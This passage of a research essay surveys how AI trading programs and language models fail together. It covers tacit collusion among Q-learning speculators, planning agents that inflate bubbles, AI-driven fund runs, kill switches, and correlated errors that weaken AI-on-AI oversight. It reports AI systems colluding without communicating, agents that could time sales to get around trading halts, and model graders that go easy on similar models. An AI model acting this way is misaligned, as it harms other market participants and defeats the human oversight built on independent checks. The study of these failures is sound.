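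More noise should therefore restore competition, and it does up to a point. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the programs colluded when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between, and that the collusion at high noise involved no threats. (This is the economist Itay Goldstein, not the philosopher who wrote with Kirk-Giannini.)

In the example of the asset worth $112, the noise traders might happen to buy ten shares in a round when both speculators buy four. The price rises to $118 and each speculator loses $24. If one of them had bought three instead, it would have lost only $15. After a few such rounds, a program's estimate of the profit from large orders can fall so low that it stops placing them, so nothing corrects the estimate. Good luck has no such lasting effect. If the noise traders sell ten shares instead, a large order earns $56 and the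 estimate becomes too high, but the program then keeps placing large orders until ordinary results bring the estimate down.

Exploration does not prevent this error, even though the programs tried each order size at random more than a million times on average. With α at 0.01, each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%. After 500 further tries, the earlier results count for less than 1% of the estimate, so a late run of bad luck can outweigh the many results before it.

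Dou and colleagues call collusion by threat "artificial intelligence" and collusion by error "artificial stupidity". In collusion by error, each program would earn more by placing larger orders, and no rival would punish it. The programs all miss this because they learn in the same way, so they fail together, even though the result is profitable.

### What collusion does to prices

Either way, prices carry less information. Dou and colleagues measure this by dividing the variance of the speculators' total orders by the variance of the noise traders' orders. In the example, a perfect cartel cuts the speculators' total from eight shares to six, which reduces the measure by 44% and leaves the price $6 below the asset's value instead of $4. They also found that more collusion went with lower liquidity and larger pricing errors under both mechanisms.

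In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the commentator Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collude". Brown points out that it means having a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves deny any agreement or intent. The objection to the label is fair, especially where the programs are only making a mistake, but other traders face the same less liquid market whatever the behavior is called. It also shows why regulators may struggle, since competition cases mostly rely on evidence of communication or intent.

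It is unknown whether this happens in real markets. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. He considers the simulations credible because the programs, unlike people in a laboratory, cannot react to being in an experiment. But the simulated market may differ from a real one. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds for their behaviour to settle. At one round per second of US trading hours, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000, and real markets and competitors change much faster. Trading firms can shorten the process by training programs in simulated markets first, but programs trained separately would then meet rivals they had never trained against.

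### Programs that plan ahead

In their next paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the programs the ability to plan, which means anticipating how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. Dou presented the work in March 2026, and Knowledge at Wharton covered it for a wider audience that October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

This market includes investors who buy because prices have been rising. Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. Competing speculators would stop buying near $110. The planning programs keep buying together, and the rising price attracts these investors, whose buying might help push it to $118. The programs then sell to them as the price falls back to $110. The same strategy works in reverse after bad news.

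*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why sustaining this is harder than holding back orders. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator gains by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator that stopped cooperating. The programs still learned to coordinate without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the price threats. They settled on this strategy when trend-chasing was strong, and it made prices considerably less stable.

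This result is a bigger problem for the multipolar-balance argument than simple collusion is. We would expect traders who know a share's true value to sell when it becomes overpriced. This market has some arbitrageurs, but their capital is limited, and the best-informed traders inflate the price. Their greater foresight let them profit more from exploiting the mispricing than from correcting it.

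### Thirty investors and one fund

The programs in these markets all gained from their restraint, but Q-learning programs in a study published by the European Central Bank converged on a choice that cost them money. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a fund with 50 investors, each owning one share. Twenty always stayed, and the other 30 were programs that each decided whether to withdraw 1 unit of money immediately or wait.

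The fund must sell 1.25 units of assets to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the cost. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how good the fund's investments are.

| Quality of investments, θ | Payoff from staying if nobody withdraws | Payoff from staying if the other 29 withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- |
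| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.05 |

An investor should withdraw from the weakest fund and stay in the strongest, whatever the others do. When the fund's strength, θ, is 0.6, the right choice depends on what she expects the others to do, as in a bank run. The Q-learning programs handled this version fairly well. All 30 withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, which is how an investor should act if she expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

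Anand and colleagues then made the payoff risky without changing its average. In this version, θ is the probability that the investments succeed. If they fail, everyone who stayed receives nothing. An investor who cares only about average returns should behave as before, but the programs now withdrew from funds with a θ as high as about 0.85. At a θ of 0.8, each program received 1 by withdrawing, but they could have averaged 1.60 each if they had all stayed.

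The learning rule explains why. Suppose a program correctly estimates the payoff from staying at 1.60. With α at 0.1, each failure cuts the estimate by a tenth, so five failures in a row reduce it to 0.94, less than the certain payoff of 1. At a θ of 0.8, the chance of five failures in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate is below 1, the program withdraws and rarely tries staying again, because it explores less as training goes on.

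Each withdrawal makes the next more likely. If 20 others have withdrawn, staying pays an average of only 1.33, and three failures in a row are enough to bring an investor's estimate of that payoff below 1. Each failure hits all the remaining investors in the same round, so their estimates fall together. The fund suffers a run even though no lender forces anyone to sell, which lenders could do in August 2007.

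Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. The effect depends on the size of the loss. When the researchers paid investors 0.75 after a failure instead of nothing, and lowered the payoff from success to keep the average the same, the programs stopped withdrawing from funds where staying was always the better choice. Slower learning only delayed the run. The researchers say permanent exploration would make the estimates more accurate but is unrealistic because experimenting costs money.

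### How language models played the same game

Anand and colleagues also gave the decision to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, which reasons in writing before it answers. Each copy read a description of the fund and decided once, without learning from past rounds.

The agents made the right choice when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, and the risk of failure hardly affected them because they calculated average payoffs. At a θ of 0.6, which is between these extremes, they correctly calculated that staying stops being worthwhile once 20 others withdraw. But in this middle range they disagreed about how many would. Some expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for all, while others assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave, or prepared for the worst. So some withdrew and others stayed, although all were copies of one model with identical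 instructions.

This partly eases the worry that copies of a model will always act alike, but their disagreement was close to chance. The researchers had set the model to give its most likely answer, and they attribute the different answers to tiny numerical variations between runs. A group that splits this way is hard to predict, and a small change in the instructions can shift all of it. When the researchers removed all mention of funds and investing but kept the payoffs the same, fewer copies withdrew.

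The copies became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. They all then reasoned that investors would withdraw if their estimates fell below some threshold, and they differed only because their estimates did. In the earlier herding experiments, language models with separate signals also mostly relied on their own.

Without the risk of failure, noisier private estimates led the Q-learning programs to withdraw more on average, but some programs still stayed, so the fund avoided a complete run. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes these programs as unresponsive to private estimates, which does not match the paper's detailed results.

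Anand and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know what kind of AI each investor uses and how its developers trained it. Their experiment supports this because investors with the same goal and the same fund behaved very differently depending on how they made decisions. It is weaker evidence about language models in general because it tested only one, which is now well behind the best available. A language model that also learned from its own past losses might behave more like the Q-learning programs.

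### One learning error with opposite results

The programs that colluded by mistake and those that ran from the fund made essentially the same error. After some bad luck, they gave up an action that was better than it looked, then gathered too little evidence to find this out. The results differed because pulling back helped the other speculators but hurt the other investors. A speculator that buys less leaves a better price for its rivals, so they all gain at other traders' expense. An investor that withdraws makes the fund sell assets at a loss, so those who stay are worse off and soon leave too.

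Competition should correct such errors by rewarding whoever avoids them. In the noisy market, a speculator that placed larger orders would have earned more. In the fund with a θ of 0.8, a lone investor who stayed while the other 29 withdrew would have averaged 1.05 instead of 1. No program learned to take these gains, though the gain in the fund was small. Programs that colluded by threat did keep one another in check, but their threats prevented competition.

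### Drexler's case that collusion can be avoided

The possibility of collusion matters to AI safety because many proposals rely on one AI to check another. Eric Drexler defends such proposals in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and restates his argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that people can readily prevent collusion among AI systems that answer questions, even if the systems are far more capable than humans and nobody trusts them individually. In his view, collusion becomes harder to establish as the systems differ more in their abilities, knowledge and roles, so people should use such differences to make it a losing strategy. For example, a user could put the same question to several separately built systems, keep them from communicating, and reward any that exposes a mistake in another's answer.

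Critics doubt that such arrangements would work on systems much smarter than their designers. Even some who find the argument convincing think the arrangements need careful design and a large group of systems, and that two very capable systems set against each other would probably collude.

Collusion by threat fits Drexler's argument well. The speculators had the same role, learned by the same method, knew the same value and met the same rivals millions of times. They also remembered the last price, which they needed in order to punish anyone. More speculators or more noise weakened this kind of collusion, which also fits his argument. A designer could probably prevent it by replacing the participants often and erasing their memories.

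The same measures would do little against collusion by error, because the programs have no arrangement to disrupt. Adding noise defeats the threats but eventually causes the error. Diversity might still help if it extended to how the systems learn. A speculator that calculated average profits, as the language models did in the fund experiment, should find that larger orders are profitable and, by placing them, take business from the others. Anand and colleagues suggest studying groups that mix Q-learning programs with language models, but they did not test any.

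Drexler's proposal also assumes that someone chooses the systems and controls what each one sees. In a market, each firm chooses its own program and has no reason to pick an unusual one just to make the whole group safer. Even the quantitative funds of 2007, which had separate owners, ended up with similar portfolios. These experiments leave open whether a careful designer could keep AI systems from colluding, but they give little reason to expect competition alone to produce the necessary diversity.

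## Selling by fixed rule in 1987, in 2025 and by automated advisers

Programs that follow fixed rules and learn nothing can still fail together. If enough investors follow a rule that makes them sell after prices fall, their sales lower prices further and the rule makes them sell again. Such rules usually protect someone, such as an investor from a large loss or an exchange from customers who cannot pay. They played a part in the crash of American shares in October 1987 and in the crypto crash of October 2025. AI advisers could soon apply similar rules for millions of small investors.

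### How portfolio insurance worked

Portfolio insurance was a strategy that American pension funds and other large investors used in the 1980s to limit their losses without a guarantee from an insurance company. A computer model set how much of a fund to keep in shares at each market level, and that amount shrank as prices fell.

Suppose a fund has $100 million and decides that it must never have less than $70 million. It can lose $30 million, and it keeps three times this cushion, $90 million, in shares and the other $10 million in cash. If shares fall 10%, the fund has $91 million left and the cushion shrinks to $21 million. It may now hold only $63 million in shares but still has $81 million, so it sells $18 million, a fifth of the value of its original shareholding.

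This is the same formula as for the forced sale of a leveraged fund in August 2007, with the cushion in place of the fund's capital and the multiple of three in place of its leverage:

3 × (3 − 1) × $30 million × 10% = $18 million.

The insured fund owes nothing to anyone, but its own rule makes it sell as if it had borrowed twice its capital.

A fund could expect to sell on time as long as few others were selling. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, reported that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October 1987, and that the amount had more than quadrupled that year. It also found that pension funds with portfolio insurance had typically put more money into shares as the market rose, because they thought they could get out quickly.

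### The crash of 19 October 1987

Share prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after the government reported a larger trade deficit than investors expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10%. A typical portfolio insurance model required a fund to sell at least a fifth of its shares after such a fall. Even on the lowest estimate of the money involved, that came to $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

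Other traders understood the formulas and could see that the insurers had fallen behind on their selling. Some hedge funds, investment banks and other institutions sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back at lower prices, much as traders do in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model of predatory trading.

On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of stock-index futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares, and nearly $2 billion of shares. Their futures sales made up over 40% of futures volume, excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. After about 2 p.m., delays in New York's electronic order system discouraged this arbitrage, and futures fell far below the value of the shares. Some investors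 then stopped buying shares because they took the low futures price as a sign that shares would fall further.

Over the episode, the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion. The New York Stock Exchange's specialists, dealers with a duty to keep trading orderly, had at most $3 billion to spend on Monday morning. The Task Force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity" because each insurer had planned to sell in a market that could absorb sales from only a few of them.

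It is less clear how much of the fall the insurers caused. The CFTC (1988) argued that a cascade between futures and shares could explain at most a brief adjustment between the two prices, which itself resulted from a general change in what shares were worth. London's share index was already down 10% at midday on Monday, before New York opened. The insurers sold roughly $6 billion that day, about 15% of the $41 billion traded in New York and Chicago. If their selling had been the whole cause, prices should have mostly recovered once it eased, as they did in August 2007. But the Dow regained only 102 of its 508 lost points on Tuesday.

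The fall had other causes, but the insurers' selling probably made it much steeper. Three firms accounted for $2.8 billion of the futures sales, so a small group with similar formulas had a large effect on the futures market, where prices fell fastest. The buyers who turned the market on Tuesday afternoon were large companies that followed no such formula. By that evening they had announced plans to buy back more than $6 billion of their own shares.

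The economist Merton Miller suggested that portfolio insurers could have announced their sales in advance, according to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*. Other investors could not tell whether a seller had bad news or was only following a formula, so an announcement might have brought in buyers sooner. But predatory traders would also have known exactly when to sell. That risk should be smaller when many such traders compete to buy back first.

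### How crypto exchanges closed positions in October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14% from its high that day. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that a smaller coin called ATOM briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, one of the largest crypto exchanges.

Many traders had bought with borrowed money through perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Some exchanges let traders hold positions worth up to 125 times their deposit. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes what happens when losses on such a position use up the deposit. Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of bitcoin futures. A 10% fall would wipe out her deposit, so the exchange's program closes her position after a fall of about 9%, while she still has $100. Traders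 call this a liquidation. If the price drops 12% before the program can sell, she has lost $1,200, but her deposit covers only $1,000 of what another trader has won.

The exchange's insurance fund normally pays the missing $200. If the fund is empty, the exchange closes the positions of customers who are winning, which is called automatic deleveraging. Each contract has a buyer and a seller, so the program can cancel a failed purchase against a profitable short sale without selling anything on the open market. Most exchanges multiply each trader's percentage profit by her leverage and close the positions with the highest scores first, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). A trader with a 50% profit and a leverage of 10 scores 5, so she loses her position before someone with a 100% profit and a leverage of 2, who scores 2.

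Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes all its trades, used automatic deleveraging more than 40 times in ten minutes, closing positions in 19,337 accounts. Chitra estimates that failed accounts owed about $100 million more than they had, and that the exchange took $45 million to $52 million more from traders with profitable positions than it needed to cover the shortfall.

Amaranth's rivals had also absorbed its losing positions, but they did so voluntarily and at a negotiated price. Traders with winning positions on Hyperliquid had no say in the closures, which may have left some of them less able to help. Suppose a market maker owns $1 million of bitcoin and has shorted $1 million of bitcoin futures, so that her gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes her short position during a crash, she is exposed to further falls in the price of her bitcoin and may sell it.

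Chitra proves that no method of automatic deleveraging can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at once. Taking the same percentage of profit from every winning trader, as a few smaller exchanges do, would be fairer than the usual ranking. Seven weeks after the crash, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was still down by nearly half, and some traders blamed the exchange for closing positions too aggressively.

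### Market makers and the size of the cascade

Market makers had pulled back before the worst of the selling. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) measures depth on Hyperliquid, meaning how much traders were offering to buy or sell within 1% of the current price. Depth fell from $1.12 billion on the morning of 9 October to $742 million a day later, and to $284 million by 8 p.m. on the 10th, Greenwich time. Trading also came to depend on fewer firms. At 6 p.m., liquidity in the average coin was as concentrated as if 8.7 firms were supplying equal shares of it. By 9 p.m., that number had fallen to 2.8. The exact amounts should be treated with some caution, because the paper's summary statistics give one coin a greater maximum depth than the whole exchange.

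Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, found from Hyperliquid's records that each dollar of forced selling triggered only about 10 to 20 cents more. This ratio corresponds to k, the cascade multiplier in the August 2007 calculation. At 0.2, feedback makes total forced selling only 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times the initial amount.

The ratio stayed low partly because the exchange's backstop took over 63% of the forced selling without sending it to the open market. The selling was also fast, with 88% of it in the first half-hour. Garcia Seuma attributes the severity of such crashes to the size of the initial shock, the number of leveraged positions exposed to it and the withdrawal of liquidity. The positions failed together mainly because their owners had made the same bet with too little money to cover losses.

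The measurement covers only Hyperliquid. If forced sales on Binance lowered prices everywhere, that drop would appear in Hyperliquid's data as part of the outside shock, so the ratio for the whole crypto market could be higher.

Nobody knows exactly how much exchanges liquidated. The usual figure is $19 billion to $20 billion in 24 hours. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* attributes more than $10 billion of that to Hyperliquid and about $2.4 billion to Binance. But Chitra puts liquidations during Hyperliquid's main 12-minute cascade at about $2.1 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a 24-hour Hyperliquid total of more than $10 billion if nearly all the forced selling came within half an hour.

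Double counting may explain part of the gap, because Hyperliquid's log records each liquidation on both sides of the trade. Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check its figure minute by minute. CoinGecko reported that $6.93 billion of positions closed in 40 minutes and called this about 70% of the total, but $6.93 billion is only 36% of CoinGecko's own total of $19 billion.

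### Two effective investors among millions of clients

Portfolio insurers served large institutions, and most small investors had nothing similar. AI advisers could change that. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which each client has an adviser built on one of a few companies' language models. The adviser assesses shares, moves the client's money towards those it rates highly, checks the risk and trades.

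Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in such an adviser's views reflects the client's own circumstances and 60% comes from the language model. On that assumption, the views of two randomly chosen clients' advisers have a correlation of 0.6 if both advisers use the same provider's model. If they use different providers, the correlation is 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288, where the 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues' comparison of language-model traders.

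The chance that two clients share a provider is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. In September 2026 one company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, and with the smaller companies included the sum is 0.66. The average correlation between clients is therefore

0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.288 ≈ 0.494.

For a very large group, the effective number of independent agents is 1 divided by the average correlation. At an average correlation of 0.494, millions of clients are equivalent to about 2.0 independent investors. If clients were spread evenly across so many providers that two clients almost never shared one, the average correlation would be 0.288, equivalent to about 3.5 independent investors.

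Two of the three inputs are loosely based on measurements. Ross and colleagues tested only seven models, and the market shares cover all uses of chatbots. Market shares for business customers may be a better guide to what financial firms buy, and using them gives an effective number of 2.7. The third input, the 40%, is an assumption that strongly affects the result. The effective number would be about 1.5 at 20% and about 6.1 at 80%.

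### Why the risk rules mattered more than the views

In Kohli's simulation, a crowd of advisers equivalent to two investors did not cause violent swings in the whole market, because their views mostly moved money from one share to another. If a million advisers all prefer Microsoft to Apple, Apple falls and Microsoft rises, but the advisers have not sold shares overall.

The automatic risk checks had a much larger effect on the market. Half the advisers used a volatility target, which cuts a client's shareholding when share prices swing more than usual. If the target is 12% a year and measured volatility rises to 24%, the adviser halves the client's shareholding. Three in ten advisers used a drawdown rule, which halves the shareholding after the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. Nearly all shares become more volatile at the same time, so these rules make advisers with quite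 different views sell together.

Kohli built the simulated market from the daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Extreme selling is measured mainly by how far the advisers alone push the market down over five days, in the worst 1% of cases. In one set of runs, they pushed it down 0.62% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as with older automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed clients once a month, on different days.

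The table shows how several changes affected extreme selling when AI advisers managed 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on extreme selling |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Twice as much personal variation in views | +6% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| Cap on the advisers' combined trading | −35% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
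| The last three changes together | −63% |

Most of the reduction in extreme selling came from varying the advisers' settings. One client's adviser might start selling after a 10% loss and another's after 20%, or they might calculate volatility over different periods. The most effective measure depended on the rule. When every adviser used a volatility target, varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. When every adviser used a drawdown rule, slower trading cut it by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect.

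Having more providers did help when false news reached only one of them. Kohli gave the advisers false bad news for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when the news reached only the clients of the dominant provider, but by 0.19% when it reached only the clients of one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, regardless of how many providers there were.

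Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing 10% of the market. The advisers would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with all three measures in place. They would have made the slower decline of 2008 slightly shallower by selling early and starting to buy again before prices reached their lowest point.

### The assumptions behind the 63%

Kohli tested 14 variations of the simulation, including different rates of trading and stronger or weaker price impact. In these, the three measures cut extreme selling by 59% to 70%, close to the original 63%. The structure of the simulation is a bigger concern than its settings.

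Kohli assigned risk rules to advisers separately from their language models, so switching a client to another provider changed her adviser's views but could not change its risk rule. The finding that provider diversity does not help is therefore partly built into the simulation. Having more providers might reduce market-wide selling if real providers designed different rules, or if the language models chose the rules themselves. But if most models recommended the same rule, the shared model would contribute to the selling.

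The simulated advisers also start with a fixed proportion of each client's money in shares and adjust it only modestly to reflect their views. A real adviser might conclude that all shares are overpriced and recommend cash. Kohli's own experiment with false news shows that such a belief can lower the whole market, and in autumn 2026 doubts about AI spending seem to have done more lasting damage than forced selling.

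The simulation represents other investors only as a formula for how prices respond to trades. It includes no rivals who buy when the advisers have pushed prices too low, so it may exaggerate the danger. It also includes no rivals who sell ahead of the advisers. This could make two of the remedies, spreading a sale over five days and stopping at a cap, look better than they are, because both leave a backlog that others may detect. In October 1987, other traders exploited the backlog that insurers carried over the weekend.

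The measures had no clear cost to clients on average, though estimates ranged from a loss of about 1% a year to a gain of nearly 3%. But a client whose adviser takes five days to sell loses more if prices keep falling, and a client with an unusual setting may ask why another client's adviser sold sooner. A firm that believes it has found the best setting has little reason to give half its clients a different one, so a regulator would probably have to require firms to vary their settings.

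The cap is hard to enforce because someone must know the combined trades of competing firms. Kohli proposes that firms pool encrypted totals and add random noise to protect clients' privacy. In simulations, this worked well with a million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise wrongly triggered the cap on about 23% of days.

### Trading halts

Circuit breakers are the main existing defence against sudden joint selling. The Task Force recommended them in 1988, along with consistent margin rules and a single agency to oversee the linked markets. American exchanges now halt all share trading if the market falls 7% in a day.

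An unplanned trading halt on Tuesday 20 October 1987 interrupted portfolio insurers' selling but did not reduce the amount their formulas required them to sell. The Chicago exchange suspended trading in stock-index futures at 12:15 p.m., and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Soon after futures trading resumed, the insurers began selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash had a more lasting effect, perhaps because the remaining sale was smaller and buyers were readily available. In October 2014, Treasury prices reversed direction without a halt.

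These are single episodes with no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened otherwise. But the difference between the two American halts suggests that a pause works best when sellers have nearly finished selling or buyers are only slow to act.

Halts also have drawbacks. Investors who need cash cannot get it during a halt, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins, which can bring it on. Eight months after the 1987 crash, Gould (1988) testified that narrow price limits would be a "self-defeating" cure because they would cause frequent shutdowns.

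A 7% threshold would also miss much of the selling in Kohli's simulation. In the worst 1% of cases, the advisers' selling typically pushed prices down about 2% over five days, far too little to trigger a halt unless other bad news arrived. A much lower threshold would catch more of this selling but stop trading on many ordinary bad days.

In October 2025, crypto markets had no mechanism for halting trading across all exchanges. *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (FTI Consulting, 2025) gives this as one reason crypto reacts to bad news faster and more strongly than other markets. Introducing such a mechanism would be difficult because the same coins trade on many exchanges in many countries. If Binance alone had halted trading, its customers could have sold elsewhere, and those with positions on several exchanges might have had to.

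### The Bank of England's tests and a market-wide switch

Supervisors are trying to find out how AI agents behave together before many of them start trading. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found in July that trading firms used more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, writing code and other lower-risk tasks. It warned that firms may rely on AI directly for trading if it starts to outperform their existing models in tests, which would raise the risk that many firms act alike.

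The Bank is working on Project Logos with the innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. In the project, agents built on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that the project aims to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She gave no results in the speech.

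Such tests cost little compared with a crash, and researchers can change one feature at a time. But firms will use private instructions, data and risk limits that the Bank may not be able to copy. If Kohli is right, researchers who test only the agents' views could find plenty of disagreement and miss the rules that make the agents sell together. Models also change every few months, so the Bank would have to keep repeating the tests.

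One of two possible remedies Breeden raised is to build public goals, such as market stability, into the agents' objectives. A poorly chosen goal could mislead every agent at once, which is also the drawback of the stabilising instructions that Ouyang and Sui proposed.

The other is a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A switch that stopped only AI agents would let people continue to trade, but it would remove the agents that were buying along with those that were selling. If agents were also the main market makers, using the switch might make prices fall further. Agents with half-finished trades would be stuck with positions they had meant to offset, as happened to the market maker whose short position the crypto exchange closed. An official would also have to decide within minutes whether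 the models were faulty or were reacting correctly to terrible news.

Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does. The programs in the Flash Crash traded thousands of contracts in seconds. Trading that fast would be impossible if a person had to check each trade, and a person who approved trades in bulk would check very little.

### Keeping a market that people can run

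Markus Brunnermeier, who helped develop the models of predatory trading and liquidity spirals, considers a future in which AI agents understand how people think but people cannot understand the agents (*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, 2026). He calls this asymmetric understanding. A trader who knows less than her rival can at least imagine what the rival might know. But an AI agent may act on concepts she does not have, so she cannot reliably predict what it will do or check what goals it is pursuing.

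For this scenario, Brunnermeier recommends making rules simpler and stricter, and separating markets so that a human fallback survives. He calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion". They could fail, for example, if agents learn when officials are likely to stop trading and sell just before they do. He presents this as preparation for an extreme case and thinks AI's benefits to finance will probably outweigh its risks.

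A separate market would help if its traders had money, did not hold the same positions and could still judge prices without AI. Such traders would resemble the companies that bought back their own shares in 1987. But separation conflicts with the findings of the Brady investigation into that crash, which blamed much of the damage on the broken link between shares and futures and recommended that regulators treat them as one market. Sellers in a separate market would also reach fewer buyers, so ordinary trading would cost more and a large sale would move prices further.

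The two recommendations could fit together if the link stayed open in normal times and closed only when AI trading failed. Human traders would then have to stay in practice, and investors would have to keep money ready, for an emergency that might not come for decades. If the AI market offered better prices every day, most customers would leave the human market unless a regulator made some of them stay. Human traders can also run out of money. In 1987 people staffed the trading floors in New York and Chicago, but the specialists had at most $3 billion to meet $20 billion or more of planned sales.

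## What carries over from trading to other AI agents

Most AI agents work outside trading, writing software, answering customers, screening job applicants and checking the work of other AI models. Rivals can balance one another in these jobs only if they don't all make the same mistakes, and if an agent that notices a mistake has both a reason and the power to act on it. Researchers have begun to test both conditions.

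### Whether models from rival companies make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on right answers. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

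Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but such a close match suggests models sold under different names may sometimes be nearly the same.

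Random picking is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If people who have never met choose the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two of them will choose the same one in 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of cases. An agreement rate of 60% would then be unremarkable.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates how often two models would choose the same wrong answer by chance. It bases this estimate on how likely the other models are to choose each wrong answer. The study tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, five times each. On its scale, 0 means that a pair shares no more errors than this baseline predicts, and 1 means that it shares the most possible. Pairs averaged about 0.14, so the excess is real but modest. However, if nearly every model tends to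 choose the same wrong answer, the baseline counts much of that agreement as chance. Such errors are the most worrying for safety because no model would catch them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether the overlap grows as models improve. Their measure has the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

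Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them if their errors are independent, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding but doesn't independently confirm it, because both teams used HuggingFace's leaderboard. Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' written answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A company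 that uses a rival's model as an inspector may therefore get lenient inspections.

### What a panel of models is worth

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten copies of one small model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The copies bet on questions about common misconceptions, and markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were all about as accurate as a single copy. Models from different families had less similar errors, and ten of those would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

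Begin and colleagues traced part of the similarity to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that people or other models rated more highly. They compared versions of the same model from before and after this training, and found that the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Developers use preference training to make models helpful and well behaved, so it might make each model safer but also make many models fail together.

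Three other studies measured errors across different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities. The last column of the table gives the effective number of independent agents, calculated with the usual formula.

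| Models | Task | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 copies of one model | Common misconceptions | 0.70 | 1.4 |
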